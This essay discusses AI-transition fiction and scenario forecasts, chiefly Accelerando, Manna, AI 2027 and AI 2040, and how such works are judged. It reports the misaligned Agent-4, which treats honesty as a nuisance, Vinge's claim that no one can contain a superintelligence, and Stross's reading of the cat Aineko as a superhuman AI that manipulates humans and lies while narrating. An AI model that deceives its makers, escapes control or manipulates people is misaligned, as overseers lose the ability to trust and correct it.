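# Fiction and scenario forecasts about the transition to advanced AI

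## What it means to narrate an AI transition

Writers can set a story in a world that very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) has already changed, or start near the present and narrate the change. The British science fiction writer Charles Stross has done both. *Singularity Sky* (2003) is set in an interstellar future that a vast AI, the Eschaton, already watches over. *Accelerando* (2005), a novel whose first part appeared in a magazine in June 2001, starts in a recognisable early twenty-first century and follows one family as the world changes around them. Both books draw on the idea of the *singularity*, which Stross took from the writer Vernor Vinge. It is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Stross, Charles* classes *Singularity Sky* as "post-Singularity"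 and calls *Accelerando* the genre's fullest attempt so far to show what a singularity would do to human life.

*Accelerando* is a *transition story*, a work of fiction or forecasting whose main subject is the change from today's world to one shaped by advanced AI. *Singularity Sky* is not one, because its superhuman AI, the Eschaton, arrived before the story begins. It instead depicts an *end state*, the lasting condition of the world after the transition, in which human societies are watched by the Eschaton.

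Several other works belong with *Accelerando*. Marshall Brain's *Manna*, put online in 2003, follows automation as it spreads from a single fast-food restaurant. Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) is about climate change, not AI, but it shows how a novelist can use many voices to narrate a worldwide change over decades. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, describes how AI might overtake people within about three years, with its central part told month by month. In July 2026 the same group, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments hold back the most powerful systems until 2040.

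### A few terms, with examples

A *superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and writers disagree about whether it would last days, years or decades. In *AI 2027* it takes most of 2027. That pace was roughly the forecasters' median guess, and they thought a takeoff up to five times faster or slower was plausible, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that under the newer plan the same development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

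An AI is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its makers intended. The example in *AI 2027* is Agent-4, a system built by a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company writes down principles for Agent-4 to follow, including honesty. But outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest, and most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. Agent-4 ends up pursuing success and treating the principles as a nuisance. OpenBrain's staff didn't choose this outcome, and they can't simply look inside the system to check its goals.

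A story's *viewpoint* is the person, group or institution through whose experience the writer tells it. In Brain's *Manna*, the viewpoint is a 15-year-old who takes orders from a computer through a headset while he changes the rubbish bags.

A *scenario forecast* is a dated narrative of one possible future, offered as a prediction that can be checked. *AI 2027* fits this definition because, for instance, it puts the first AI able to replace the best human programmers in March 2027. It doesn't fit the established meaning of "scenario", which governments generally use more loosely. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five different futures, states that none is a prediction, and declines to estimate their likelihood. The office built the original set in 2023 by giving each of five large uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which yields 32 combinations.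 Analysts discarded incoherent combinations until 13 remained, and experts voted for the final five. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also presents five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in the field to an explosive acceleration, as starting points for policy planning.

A set of scenarios like the British one is useful if it covers a wide enough range to expose weak policies. One of the five, "Take-Off", has misaligned systems and a race that pushes safety aside, much like *AI 2027*. The civil servants can be content if the real future includes something from each of their five scenarios, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues committed to a single course of events and invited people to measure how far reality departs from it.

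### To entertain, to predict, to recommend

Ursula K. Le Guin objected to readers treating novelists as forecasters. "I am not predicting, or prescribing. I am describing," she wrote in her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a novel about a planet of androgynous people. She left prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists, and claimed to describe the present through an invented world. Charles Stross is blunter. In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...*, a 2023 essay for Scientific American, he complained of "dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals". He wrote that science fiction authors are popular entertainers with a living to earn, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental".

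Those disclaimers distinguish between transition stories meant to entertain, to predict and to recommend. "Entertain" is too narrow a word for what Le Guin was doing unless it includes unsettling readers or making them notice something about their own time. Still, the test is how the book affects its reader. *The Left Hand of Darkness* is no worse a novel because humans haven't become androgynous, and *Accelerando* doesn't get worse each time a decade turns out differently from the one Stross invented.

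A forecast is worse if its predictions turn out wrong, or at least the errors need explaining. *AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal and states that it isn't recommending anything. It makes concrete claims in the hope that people can work out years later who was right, so calling it only a story would be a poor defence of any errors.

Checking such a forecast fairly is harder than comparing dates, though. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their *modal* (single most likely) year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030, so he thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without one. A reader who declares the forecast wrong on 1 January 2028 would be refuting a claim that Lifland never made. A narrative also has no good way to show this kind of doubt. The AI Futures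 Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) conceded that it is awkward to write that "with 38% probability" a government nationalises an industry and then continue the story. The project put its probabilities in footnotes and supplements, so a fair judge has to read those too.

*AI 2027* was also meant to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures. If frightened readers did steer, the forecast would turn out wrong, partly because it had been persuasive. I think nobody has a neat solution to this problem.

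The AI Futures Project described *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. If the US and China never sign the agreement at the centre of the plan, that alone doesn't make it a bad plan. As a recommendation, it should be judged on whether the result would be good and whether the steps would work if someone tried them.

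The second of those questions still involves prediction. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote parts of the later scenario, explained the ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good choices, by stipulation, while other countries behave as they plausibly would, including by trying to thwart the United States when that serves their interests. America's choices in the scenario therefore shouldn't be scored as forecasts, but a claim like "If America did this, China would agree" is a prediction that can be wrong.

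Objections can therefore be sorted by whether they reject a scenario's stipulations or accept them and dispute what follows. The objection that Congress is gridlocked and won't act raises a real obstacle, but one the authors deliberately set aside. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a better objection. The reader accepted the stipulation but asked why American politicians alarmed enough to strike such a deal with China would leave the AI companies in private hands, when the legal means to take them over already exist.

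The project has its own version of this test. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* urged people with policy proposals to write them out as stories, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each actor is doing what serves it best given what the others are doing. The project's staff caught one of their own mistakes this way. They wanted the two powers to agree to a pause early on, then realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not yet exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to build it. They consider passing the test necessary for a proposal to be adopted, but not sufficient.

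Many works serve more than one purpose. Basic Income News' *Review of Marshall Brain, "Manna"* (2014) treats the novel as a case for basic income, a regular payment to everyone, made through science fiction. The novel's opening also once included a date that readers could check. A forum post by giblfiz, *robotic doom?* (2003), quotes the opening as it stood that August, which has the robotic takeover starting in a restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, on May 17, 2010. The text now on Brain's website keeps the day but omits the year. Removing the year means that readers can no longer say the sentence turned out false, but it doesn't change the novel's argument about wages and machines.

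Forecasts also borrow from fiction. Alexander rewrote the forecasters' material for *AI 2027* to make it engaging, and they credit him with the fun parts. Good prose makes a forecast easier to read to the end, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true.

### How long, through whose eyes, and until when

Anyone who sets out to narrate a transition has to decide how long the change takes, who sees it, and where the story stops.

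The chapter headings of *AI 2027* advance several months at a time through 2025 and 2026, one month at a time through 2027, and then whole years at a time in the darker of its two endings. *AI 2027* gives the most detail to the period when, in its account, the outcome is settled. A takeoff this short also limits who can affect it. The two endings diverge on a six-to-four vote by a committee of company and government officials, because there is no time for an election or a new generation of researchers. *AI 2040* covers roughly fourteen years, which gives voters, treaties and inspectors time to affect the outcome.

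Viewpoint determines what readers can know and what they are likely to feel. Brain's teenage narrator finds the voice in his headset creepy for a day or so, then rather restful. His father sees the headset and tells him that he has become a piece of a robot. Neither would have seen the company's accounts, but the narrator can report that the chain saved nearly $100 million a year by cutting more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, because he is looking back from much later in life. *AI 2027* almost never takes the viewpoint of someone like this restaurant worker. The narrative moves between OpenBrain, the White House and the Chinese leadership, and the public mostly appears as a protest of 10,000 people or a company's net approval rating of minus 35%.

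The scenarios stop at different points. The darker ending of *AI 2027* runs to the middle of 2030 and then covers the years to 2035 in one paragraph. The main text of *AI 2040* ends around the arrival of superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten notes that an epilogue and a supplement on the government of space cover what people and machines do with the universe afterwards.

### The charge of the thin end state

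A common complaint about choices like these is that transition stories describe the transition at length but the resulting world only briefly. The two AI Futures Project scenarios seem at first to fit this complaint, but *Manna* does not. Its later chapters describe daily life in a society that has already made the transition, including the day or two the narrator takes to learn to use the computer system that surgeons have connected to his brain.

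"Thin" could also mean either that a work gives the end state few pages or that it leaves basic matters open, such as who holds power and what people do all day. The paragraph on 2035 in *AI 2027* is thin only in the first sense, since it is very short but states quite exactly who controls the Earth, what covers its surface, and what has happened to the human race.

How much detail a work needs about its end state depends on the work's purpose. A novelist may have good reasons not to show the final world, and forecasters can be right about 2027 without having anything useful to add about 2060. Detail matters most in a recommendation. Alexander himself gives the reason in *Introducing Plan A*, where he argues that people need to know what they are aiming for to regulate or react well, and that at present they can't even picture AI going well. By that standard, it is fair to ask how clearly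 *AI 2040* shows the world it is meant to lead to.

A narrative can also describe a future without showing how it came about. Le Guin set her novel in the "Ekumenical Year 1490–97", a date in an invented calendar, and did not trace a path to it from the reader's century. The Government Office for Science did something similar for practical reasons. AI was changing so quickly that any account of successive models would soon be out of date, so the Office concentrated on what the world might look like by 2030. An official can test a policy against each of the five worlds it describes and still not know which decisions in 2027 or 2028 would bring one of them about.

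## Accelerando, a family's history of the singularity (2001–2005)

### The wall across the future

Stross decided to write about the transition that Le Guin left out, despite a well-known argument that nobody could. Vinge (1993), a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, argued in *Technological Singularity* that people can't describe the world beyond the singularity, and that novelists were the first to notice this.

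The core of the argument goes back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

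Vinge built Good's paragraph into a longer case, which runs roughly like this:

1. People will soon create an intelligence greater than their own. It might be a computer, a network together with its users, a person joined very closely to a computer, or a biologically improved brain. All but the last depend on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.
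2. The new intelligence takes over the work of designing its successors. It is better at the work than people were, so each successor arrives sooner than the last.
3. Governments can't prevent this, even if it terrifies them, because whoever abstains loses to whoever doesn't.
4. Nobody can keep such a mind locked up. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, they would find a way out.
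5. Speed is only the weak form of superhumanity. A dog's mind that ran very fast for a thousand years of doggy living would probably never reach a human insight, and a strongly superhuman mind would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.
6. People's existing models of the world therefore stop working, and they can't predict what comes next.

The fifth step matters most to a novelist. Good's explosion by itself makes the future arrive quickly, but a writer can still describe it. Vinge's claim that the future becomes indescribable rests only on the analogy with the dog. The second step can also fail, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Vinge allowed that hardware might similarly level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

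Vernor Vinge thought that writers of hard science fiction, the branch that tries to respect known science, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place unknowable events millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations led to such events within decades.

### Nine stories, three generations

Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) approaches the singularity in three parts, titled "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". Each contains three stories, and all nine first appeared in the American magazine Asimov's Science Fiction between June 2001 and December 2004. Manfred Macx leads the first part and his daughter Amber the second. Amber's son Sirhan joins them in the third. Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) lists Hugo nominations for three of the stories and for the novel. Like Manfred, who gives all his inventions away, Stross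 released the text online for free copying.

| Story | Approximate date | State of the world |
|---|---|---|
| "Lobsters" | early 2010s | Software in Manfred's glasses does much of his thinking, and researchers are copying lobsters' nervous systems into computers |
| "Troubadour" | three years later | Companies run by software own one another |
| "Tourist" | about 2020 | Factories produce most of the planet's new thinking power |
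| "Halo" | 2030s | Teenagers with brain implants mine the moons of Jupiter |
| "Router" | 2040s | A copy of Amber flies towards an alien relay station while machines at home dismantle Mercury |
| "Nightfall" | 2050s | Self-aware corporations have displaced people, hundreds of millions of whom now live as software |
| "Curator" | 2070s | Mars, Venus and the Moon are coming apart; Earth is still whole |
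| "Elector" | 2080s | Refugees live beneath giant balloons in Saturn's atmosphere |
| "Survivor" | some three centuries on | People have settled around a brown dwarf, a body too small to become a star |

The narrator states most of these decades directly. The last gap comes from a remark that the settlers have been busy for about ten gigaseconds (ten billion seconds, or 317 years). The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005), a blog review, cautioned that Stross wrote the chapters as independent stories. It also traced the first few to the matching chapters of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

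The economy is the first thing to become strange. Manfred has hardly any money but has everything he needs. A consumer group pays for his hotel and a Scottish band pays for his transport pass, because the ideas he gives away have made other people rich. His former fiancée Pamela, who works for the American tax authorities, tells him he owes $12,362,916.51. By the 2040s, cheap anti-ageing drugs have ruined the insurers, whose business assumed that people would keep falling ill and dying. By the 2070s, a set of allocation programs called Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism, and no human can take full part in it without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

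Stross gets most of his jokes from the law, which usually lags a few decades behind technology. In the first story, an AI that claims to work for the KGB is afraid to use commercial translation software because of the licence terms. The AI turns out to be the uploaded lobsters, looking for a way out (Glenn, 2022, *Hadron Age SF (42)*). Twenty years later, Amber fills in an American environmental form that asks about endangered species near her mine, which is on an airless moon of Jupiter. In "Elector", the refugees' leaflet lists forming a limited liability company as forbidden, alongside slavery. This ban also has a serious point, given what corporations did to humanity in "Nightfall".

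Changes to bodies and identity come in steps small enough that none seems decisive. Vinge had suggested that amplifying human intelligence would be an easier way to reach the singularity than building AI from nothing, and Manfred has already amplified his own considerably. When a teenager in Edinburgh steals his glasses, Manfred can't remember who he is, and the thief starts introducing himself as Macx. Amber grows up with half her mind running on processors outside her skull. In "Router" she and her crew are software inside a starship the size of a drinks can, while another Amber goes on living near Jupiter. By the 2080s the human population is six billion, or sixty billion if copies are counted.

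The early stories' predictions have held up unevenly. The KGB caller learned English by running a billion-node neural network over *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street*, which roughly resembles how language models learn. But Stross was wrong about courts breaking up Microsoft and about a deep depression in the space industry around 2020, when private launch companies were growing fast. According to *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, most of the first story's technology only just existed by then, about a decade behind schedule.

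### Breakfast with Pamela

Stross covers this much time in nine stories partly by keeping the family's arguments simple. Manfred and Pamela have the first one over breakfast in Amsterdam. He says he won't have children because the world is changing too fast for anyone to make a twenty-year promise. She replies that their country is deep in debt, that its old people may end up freezing on street corners, and that he is running away. When Manfred brings up the share of the Andromeda galaxy that aliens have turned into computers, Pamela says she doesn't care because it's too far away. A reader who doesn't understand the part about the aliens can still follow the argument and may well side with her.

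The quarrels also let Stross skip years without narrating them. By "Troubadour" the couple are divorcing, and their daughter is a frozen embryo. Pamela has joined a movement of parents who refuse to let doctors screen embryos for genetic faults, and Manfred can't bear it. In "Halo", set nearly two decades later, Amber is a teenager among children with engineered brains, and she has to make do with implants and external processors because of her mother's beliefs. Her parents' old dispute explains her body, her resentment and her head start as a machine-assisted mind.

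Amber's own quarrel with her mother, Pamela, is about school. Amber is eight and says the other children will beat her up, but Pamela insists that she go. Amber telephones her father, and although Pamela has a court order against him, she did not think to get one against his partner. The dispute continues at Jupiter, where an imam who has spent two years alone in a spacecraft arrives and tells Amber that her mother's "motive is polluted". Later, the Amber who went to the stars comes home and meets Sirhan, a grown son whom her other self had while she was away.

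A child takes nearly twenty years to grow up however fast computers improve, so a family gives the reader a steady measure of time. This also limits the approach to slower transitions, because Amber would still be an embryo at the end of a takeoff that lasted days, or even a year or two.

Aineko is the only other member of the household who lasts from the first story to the final one. It starts as a robot cat that Manfred improves in his spare time. In an online discussion, *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, Stross (2003) explained that he made the name from Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Pamela tampers with the cat during the marriage, and Manfred keeps trusting it with his passwords, which the narrator calls unwise.

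### Babies and processors

The narrator tells most of the large-scale history between scenes, in bulletins that often open with "Welcome to" and the decade. The early bulletins compare births with chip production. In "Troubadour", 45,000 babies are born each day, and their brains add 10²³ MIPS to the solar system's computing power. (One MIPS is a million instructions per second, an old and rough measure of computing speed.) Factories make thirty million microprocessors a day, which add the same amount. The narrator says that in another ten months, new machines will be adding more computing power than new babies.

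In "Halo", human brains contribute about 10²⁸ MIPS and processors 10³³. The processors' numbers double every twenty million seconds, or about 7.6 months, so they nearly triple every year and multiply about 56,000 times in ten years. In "Tourist", set some ten years earlier, the doubling time was fourteen months, which gives a factor of only 380 over a decade, so the growth is speeding up, as Vinge's second step requires.

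Computing power in Accelerando grows unevenly. When "Router" opens, the narrator puts it at about 1,000 MIPS per gram of planetary matter. The planets weigh 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, so the total is 2 × 10³³ MIPS, only twice the figure in "Halo". The narrator explains that nearly all the matter is out of reach inside the planets. Then machines start taking the planets apart, and by the last bulletin in the same story the total is 10⁴² MIPS. That is about 29 doublings, or one around every four months if ten years have gone by. The human share of the solar system's thinking has fallen from one part in 100,000 to one part in a hundred trillion, although there are as many people as before.

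These figures are unreliable as a model of computing. Stross's number of daily births in the 2010s is about an eighth of the real one, and the lower limit that "Lobsters" gives for a human brain's capacity is roughly ten million times smaller than the figure "Halo" implies. But the bulletins let Stross be exact about a process that no character could witness, so he doesn't have to explain it in the scenes. At the point in "Router" that the narrator calls the moment of maximum change, Amber's crew are almost three light years away, arguing about her love life in an imaginary bar aboard their ship.

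### Too many ideas

Manfred takes in more than a megabyte of text a day just to stay current, and the early prose is packed to match, often with a patent scheme, a brand name and a piece of invented slang in the same line. Glenn found the first three stories heavy with jargon, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the telling as dense with speculation and information. The style can be defended, because when Manfred complains in "Tourist", barely in his thirties, that he can no longer cope with the pace of change, a reader who has struggled through the previous seventy pages knows how he feels. But some readers will stop before they reach that point.

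Maria (2009), in *Why you should read Charles Stross*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, wrote that Stross risks losing the reader's attachment to his characters by copying them so many times. Maria compared the effect to the second half of *Wuthering Heights*, where pale versions of the original cast repeat the old drama, and found it "less satisfying emotionally", though good at making a reader feel the force of questions about free will and personal identity.

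That criticism also applies to the use of family quarrels as a device. Readers can follow the quarrels because the pattern stays the same: a child feels controlled, a parent feels abandoned and lawyers get involved. By the third generation, the reader has seen this argument several times. A more developed Sirhan might have needed a grievance that only someone born in the 2050s could have, which Stross would then have had to explain.

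### Around the wall, or up against it

In the last part, the superhuman descendants of people and their software, whom the humans call the Vile Offspring, rebuild the inner solar system as a Matrioshka brain. This is a set of nested shells of computers around the sun, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. The shells block so much light that Earth's plants begin to starve. Prudent beings of roughly human intelligence try to leave, first for Saturn and later for the brown dwarf.

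Nobody finds out what the Offspring want. They make living copies of historical people, go through their experiences, and send them on to Saturn, where charities give them bodies and the leaflet. The leaflet lists possible motives, including historical study, entertainment, revenge and "economic forgery". The narrator compares humans trying to follow events near the sun to tapeworms trying to follow their host's conversation, an analogy similar to Vinge's dog.

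Stross concedes that people can't understand such minds, but disputes that a story has to stop when they appear. A refugee can report that the Moon has turned into a polished silver ball and that rent on Saturn is free without knowing why. In *Accelerando* the wall surrounds a region of space, and people outside it still deal with debts, elections and their mothers. They aren't sure they have crossed anything. One bulletin is dated a gigasecond (about 32 years) after the singularity, but includes an admission that nobody knows quite when it happened, or whether it did.

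*Accelerando* devotes many pages to the world after the transition, which other stories of this kind have been accused of rushing through. In one free edition, the first two of the three "Singularity" stories fill 78 pages, against 73 for the whole of "Slow Takeoff". The leaflet covers housing, crime, citizenship and education, and says that a murderer must pay for the victim's new body. But these details describe a poor community on the edge of the new order. Stross says little about the powers at its centre beyond their location, energy supply and nickname.

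His solution also requires the powers to leave the suburb alone. Vinge faced the same difficulty in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and invented a physics that confines superintelligences to certain parts of the galaxy. Stross's reason, as one commenter on the LessWrong post recalled it, is economic. Life inside the Matrioshka brain changes so fast that any mind that leaves, even briefly, is ruined, and by the time a probe sent to another star reported back, the economy would have turned over a billion times. The commenter didn't believe this would hold, because an investor who cares only about the next second can still buy a contract from someone who cares about the second after that, and a long enough chain of such contracts would give distant planets a price today.

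The post's simpler objection was that a single expansionist mind would be enough to overrun the human refuges. In a follow-up, *Nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, the same writer imagined a gentle transition without very robust safeguards, and guessed that most biological humans would die or die out ten to eighty years after it. The objection is a good one, because *Accelerando* makes a persuasive case that people could go on telling stories beside a superintelligence for as long as it let them, but gives much weaker reasons to think it would.

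Stross commented on the post that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than it assumed. He wrote that the narrator is Aineko, a superhuman AI that long ago worked out that people are easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet cat. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth story, and the survivors in the ninth are simulations that Aineko is running for its own purposes.

Some of the text fits Stross's account. The narrator addresses the reader as "human" in the second story and as "little tapeworm" in the eighth, and nobody in the family talks like that. If Stross is right, the refugees offer no view from outside the wall, because the only record of their lives comes from something on the far side of it that lies when convenient. Vinge would then have been right on nearly every point. But readers who take the ending as human survival aren't being careless. The post's author had read the novel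 and either missed or forgotten Stross's reading, which Stross was explaining twenty years after publication.

### What Stross came to believe

Many readers took the novel as a statement of Stross's own beliefs. Overcoming Bias's *Stross on Singularity* quotes his complaint that people who wrote to him after reading it assumed he was "some kind of fire-breathing extropian zealot" (extropians are enthusiasts for overcoming human limits through technology). He set out to correct them in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), though he conceded that he couldn't prove a singularity would never happen. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted his expectation that there would be no hard take-off, no slow one, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind.

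One of Stross's reasons was a guess about what people will want to buy. He expected machines that treat their owners' needs as their own and have no inner self to compete with those needs. He wrote that such a machine would be no more likely to raise its own intelligence and acquire new motives than a person's right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off on it.

This objection disputes Good's step from a machine that "could design even better machines" to one that does. It isn't strong, because the machine doesn't need ambitions of its own. An engineer who asks it for a better machine supplies the motive, and Vinge's third step gives the engineer's employer good reason to ask. Stross was more cautious about copying minds into computers. He thought it was not obviously impossible, but expected fierce theological arguments if it came close to happening.

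Later that year he told Locus that science fiction had grown lazy about its stock ideas. He listed faster-than-light travel, time travel, alien contact and AI as more or less plausible things that may never exist. Stross (2018) broadened the complaint in a talk, *Dude, you broke the future*. He argued that science fiction writers share the assumptions of their society, so they look at the shiny surface of a technology and forget to ask how people will use it or whose interests a story of progress serves.

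His recent remarks are harsher. In the 2025 comments he called singularity thinking a re-implementation of Christianity by people who believe they have left religion behind. He also called current AI "a hype bubble" and was "pretty certain" that it would burst within months, which it did not. In a *Charlie's Diary* post dated December 2025 (Stross 2026), he maintains that language models aren't intelligent and that they slow programmers down. He based the second claim on a study in which developers felt 20% faster with AI tools but worked 19% slower. That result was striking for the tools those developers had, but it is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

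He has been working since 2015 on *Ghost Engine*, a space opera he doesn't expect to be published before 2027. Its setting has no general AI, no uploaded minds "and above all no singularity". It does have faster-than-light travel, which he admits is a necessary hand-wave, because without it everyone would be stuck on one planet and he couldn't write a space opera.

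## Manna, automation seen by a fast-food worker (2003)

Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, starts the transition in *Manna* with a PC in the back corner of a hamburger restaurant. Its software can draw up a schedule, read the tills and talk, and the transition needs nothing more for about the first ten years. The story has no singularity either, and at first it has nothing that most people would call a robot.

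### The voice in the headset

The fictional Burger-G chain has 1,000 restaurants. Some are clean and friendly while others are chaotic, and one bad visit can put a customer off all of them. The company therefore pays a consultant to write Manna 1.0, a program that will do the managers' job the same way everywhere. In Brain's early text, which still has its dates, the program goes live in Cary in May 2010.

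The Manna program uses the tills to work out how many customers have come through, and so when the bins will be full and the toilets dirty. The time clock shows who is at work. The program then assigns jobs through headsets, one small step at a time. When Jane arrives in the women's toilet, the voice asks her to put out the wet-floor cone. She does it and says "OK", and the voice gives her the next step. Afterwards, it tells Lisa to check the sinks. The program can't inspect or clean anything itself, so it relies on about fifty employees to do both.

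Burger-G takes this first step to save money. After three months of adjustments, the staff do nearly twice as much work. Burger-G puts Manna into all its restaurants in 2011 and saves $250 million on managers' pay and staffing, or $250,000 per restaurant.

Rival chains start installing similar systems in 2012, and by about 2014 nearly every American business with a large minimum-wage workforce has one. The narrator says they had to do it to compete. Vinge made the same argument about governments and superhuman AI. A restaurant owner who finds the headsets distasteful can go without them, but would give up $250,000 a branch.

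### "Minimum wage or zero"

The workers' position gets worse over several software updates. Version 2.0 can telephone staff and call in replacements. Version 3.0 can fire people. A friend of the narrator's arrives late for the third time and works normally for half an hour before the voice asks him to walk to the back of the store, where a security guard is waiting with three sheets of paper. Version 4.0 times every task. A worker who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a job with an industry average of 3 minutes 30 seconds is told immediately, and anyone who is slow too often loses the job.

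By version 4.0, the different companies' systems are exchanging information, including each worker's record of lateness, speed and customer ratings. Workers are trapped in their jobs because anyone fired by one employer will not be hired by any other. The narrator calls this blacklisting, and the threat of it makes every other instruction harder to refuse. When Manna calls to ask whether someone can "help", the worker is expected to arrive in under ten minutes, and too many refusals lead to dismissal and the blacklist.

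The last mechanism is the loss of bargaining power. Asking for a raise is pointless because a worker can only threaten to leave for another business, which uses the same kind of software and pays the same minimum wage. Plenty of unemployed people would take the job. By then Manna directs about half of all American workers, and employers have started using the headsets in better-paid jobs. Hospitals divide a heart operation into opening the chest, grafting the arteries and closing the chest, and train lower-paid technicians to do some of these steps.

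In his wage argument, Brain doesn't consider competition for fast workers. Records detailed enough to expose slow workers would also let every rival employer identify the fast ones, and an employer could profit by offering them a little more. Brain could reply that step-by-step instructions leave little room for skill, but then it's odd that Manna puts so much emphasis on individual speed.

Parts of the system are common by 2026. Delivery and ride-hailing apps assign jobs one at a time, collect ratings on workers, and can lock them out. Warehouse companies time how long their staff take on each item. Brain saw early that software could take over the supervisor's work before machines could take over the cleaner's. But a driver dropped by one app can often sign up with another, while the shared records in *Manna* remove that option. Software in a workplace is therefore weak evidence for the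 rest of his story.

### From headsets to dormitories

In Brain's account, the robots come later because they still lack computer vision, though the other problems, including fine hand control, are already solved. University researchers link 1,000 games consoles into a machine with roughly the power of a human brain, and in 2016 they make the first real breakthrough in vision. Two years later their robot delivers a pizza. In late 2023 a chip company starts selling a vision module for $8,000, and by 2030 most large retailers are replacing their staff as fast as they can.

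The change is quick partly because Burger-G already has a program that breaks every restaurant job into small steps and gives them to workers in order through headsets. A tired teenager can follow these steps on autopilot, so the work is already half automated. In Brain's story, the company sends the same kind of instructions to robots instead of people at the restaurant in Cary where it first tried Manna.

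This part has been less accurate as a prediction. Computers became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, but people still clean most restaurant toilets in 2026, so sight can't have been the only thing robots lacked. Airliners also still have human pilots, whereas those in the story have had none since 2015, after two pilots working for terrorists killed nearly 50,000 people in 2012.

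The narrator, Jacob Lewis, keeps his job longer than most because he has become a teacher and then an administrator. Manna dismisses him on a Friday afternoon. It knows that his bank account is nearly empty, that no other job exists for him and that no friend has offered him a bed, so two robots put him on a bus. By 2050 the unemployed live in buildings made of terrafoam, a cheap fired-clay foam. Each building is a windowless brown cube, 417 feet on each side, designed for 76,800 people in rooms five feet by ten. The robots have begun adding bunk beds to double the capacity.

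Cost saving again drives the change, because the government has found that housing and feeding people directly is cheaper than sending them welfare cheques. Residents get acceptable food and may go for walks, but polite robots turn them back at an invisible boundary with excuses about construction work or a rabid dog. In his review of the book, Karl Widerquist described these places as "humane, but highly restricted and regimented".

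Tens of millions of people lose their jobs in a country that still holds elections, and Brain takes just two paragraphs to explain why they don't elect somebody who would help them. Only candidates whom the rich support can get on the ballot, and cameras, microphones and phone taps left over from earlier terrorist scares let the authorities jail anyone who even discusses a protest. The narrator doesn't say who restricted the ballot, when they did it or whether anyone resisted, although he was an adult living in the country at the time.

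### Two visitors and a catalogue

The hopeful half of the book begins when Jacob finds two volunteers from the Australia Project, Linda and Cynthia, in his room with a catalogue of more than 3,000 pages. Years earlier, Jacob's father bought him two shares in a company called 4GC, and these entitle Jacob and one other person to emigrate.

In one early edition of 55 pages, the part about the new society runs from page 23 to the end, so it is longer than the part about the collapse of the old one. Brain explains how Australians eat, travel, shop, exercise, design clothes and choose where to live. He covers the founding of their society in about three pages, all within the visitors' sales talk.

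In their account, Eric Renson, an American from the open-source software movement, saw what Manna would lead to. He tried to fight it and "realized that was impossible". In 2012 he started 4GC and raised a trillion dollars by selling a billion shares at $1,000 each, with a limit of one per user. He paid the Australian government $250 billion for 1.5 million square miles of outback, about half the continent, and spent roughly $600 billion on everything a billion people would need to support themselves. The citizens of Australia then decided to merge with the project, which brought in the rest of the continent.

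Cynthia calls this last event "the amazing part", but she doesn't explain it enough. An entire country gave up private property, and the reader never learns what the argument was about or who lost it. The story covers Renson's failed fight against Manna in half a sentence. Jacob can hardly press for details before he signs, since he had never heard of the project until that afternoon and the alternative is another night in the dormitory.

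He signs a sheet of nine principles. They require equality, complete recycling, truthfulness, obedience to the rules and doing no harm, and they abolish anonymity and ownership. The other two are "Live your life" and "Better and better". Everybody receives 1,000 credits a week, whether or not they do anything. Robots do the work, the sun and wind supply the power, and the credits ration whatever is finite. A home costs 100 to 500 credits a week and Cynthia's outfit cost 6, so many people don't spend their whole allowance.

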